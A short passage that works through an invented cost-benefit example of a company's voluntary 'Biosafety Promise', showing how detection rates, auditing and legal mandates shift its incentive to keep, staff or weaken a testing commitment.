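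In an invented example, the "Biosafety Promise" brings the company $2 million a year in goodwill. Each year there is a 20% chance that the company will cut the tests short, and being caught would cost it $50 million. If outsiders would notice one breach in ten, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million = $1 million a year, so the company leaves the promise in place and continues to risk breaking it. If auditors raise the chance of detection to one in two, the expected cost rises to $5 million, which is more than the promise is worth.

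The company could then hire enough staff to reduce the chance of a breach to 1%, which would cut the expected cost to $250,000. Hiring them is worthwhile if they cost less than $1.75 million a year. If they cost more, the company does better to delete the promise or make it too vague to break. Stricter checking can therefore lead to better testing at one company and a weaker written promise at another, depending on how much the tests cost.

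If the law itself set the four-week minimum, the company could not avoid it by rewriting its policy, and would have to pay for the staff or risk the penalty. It could still have the biologists work through the same outdated questions every time.
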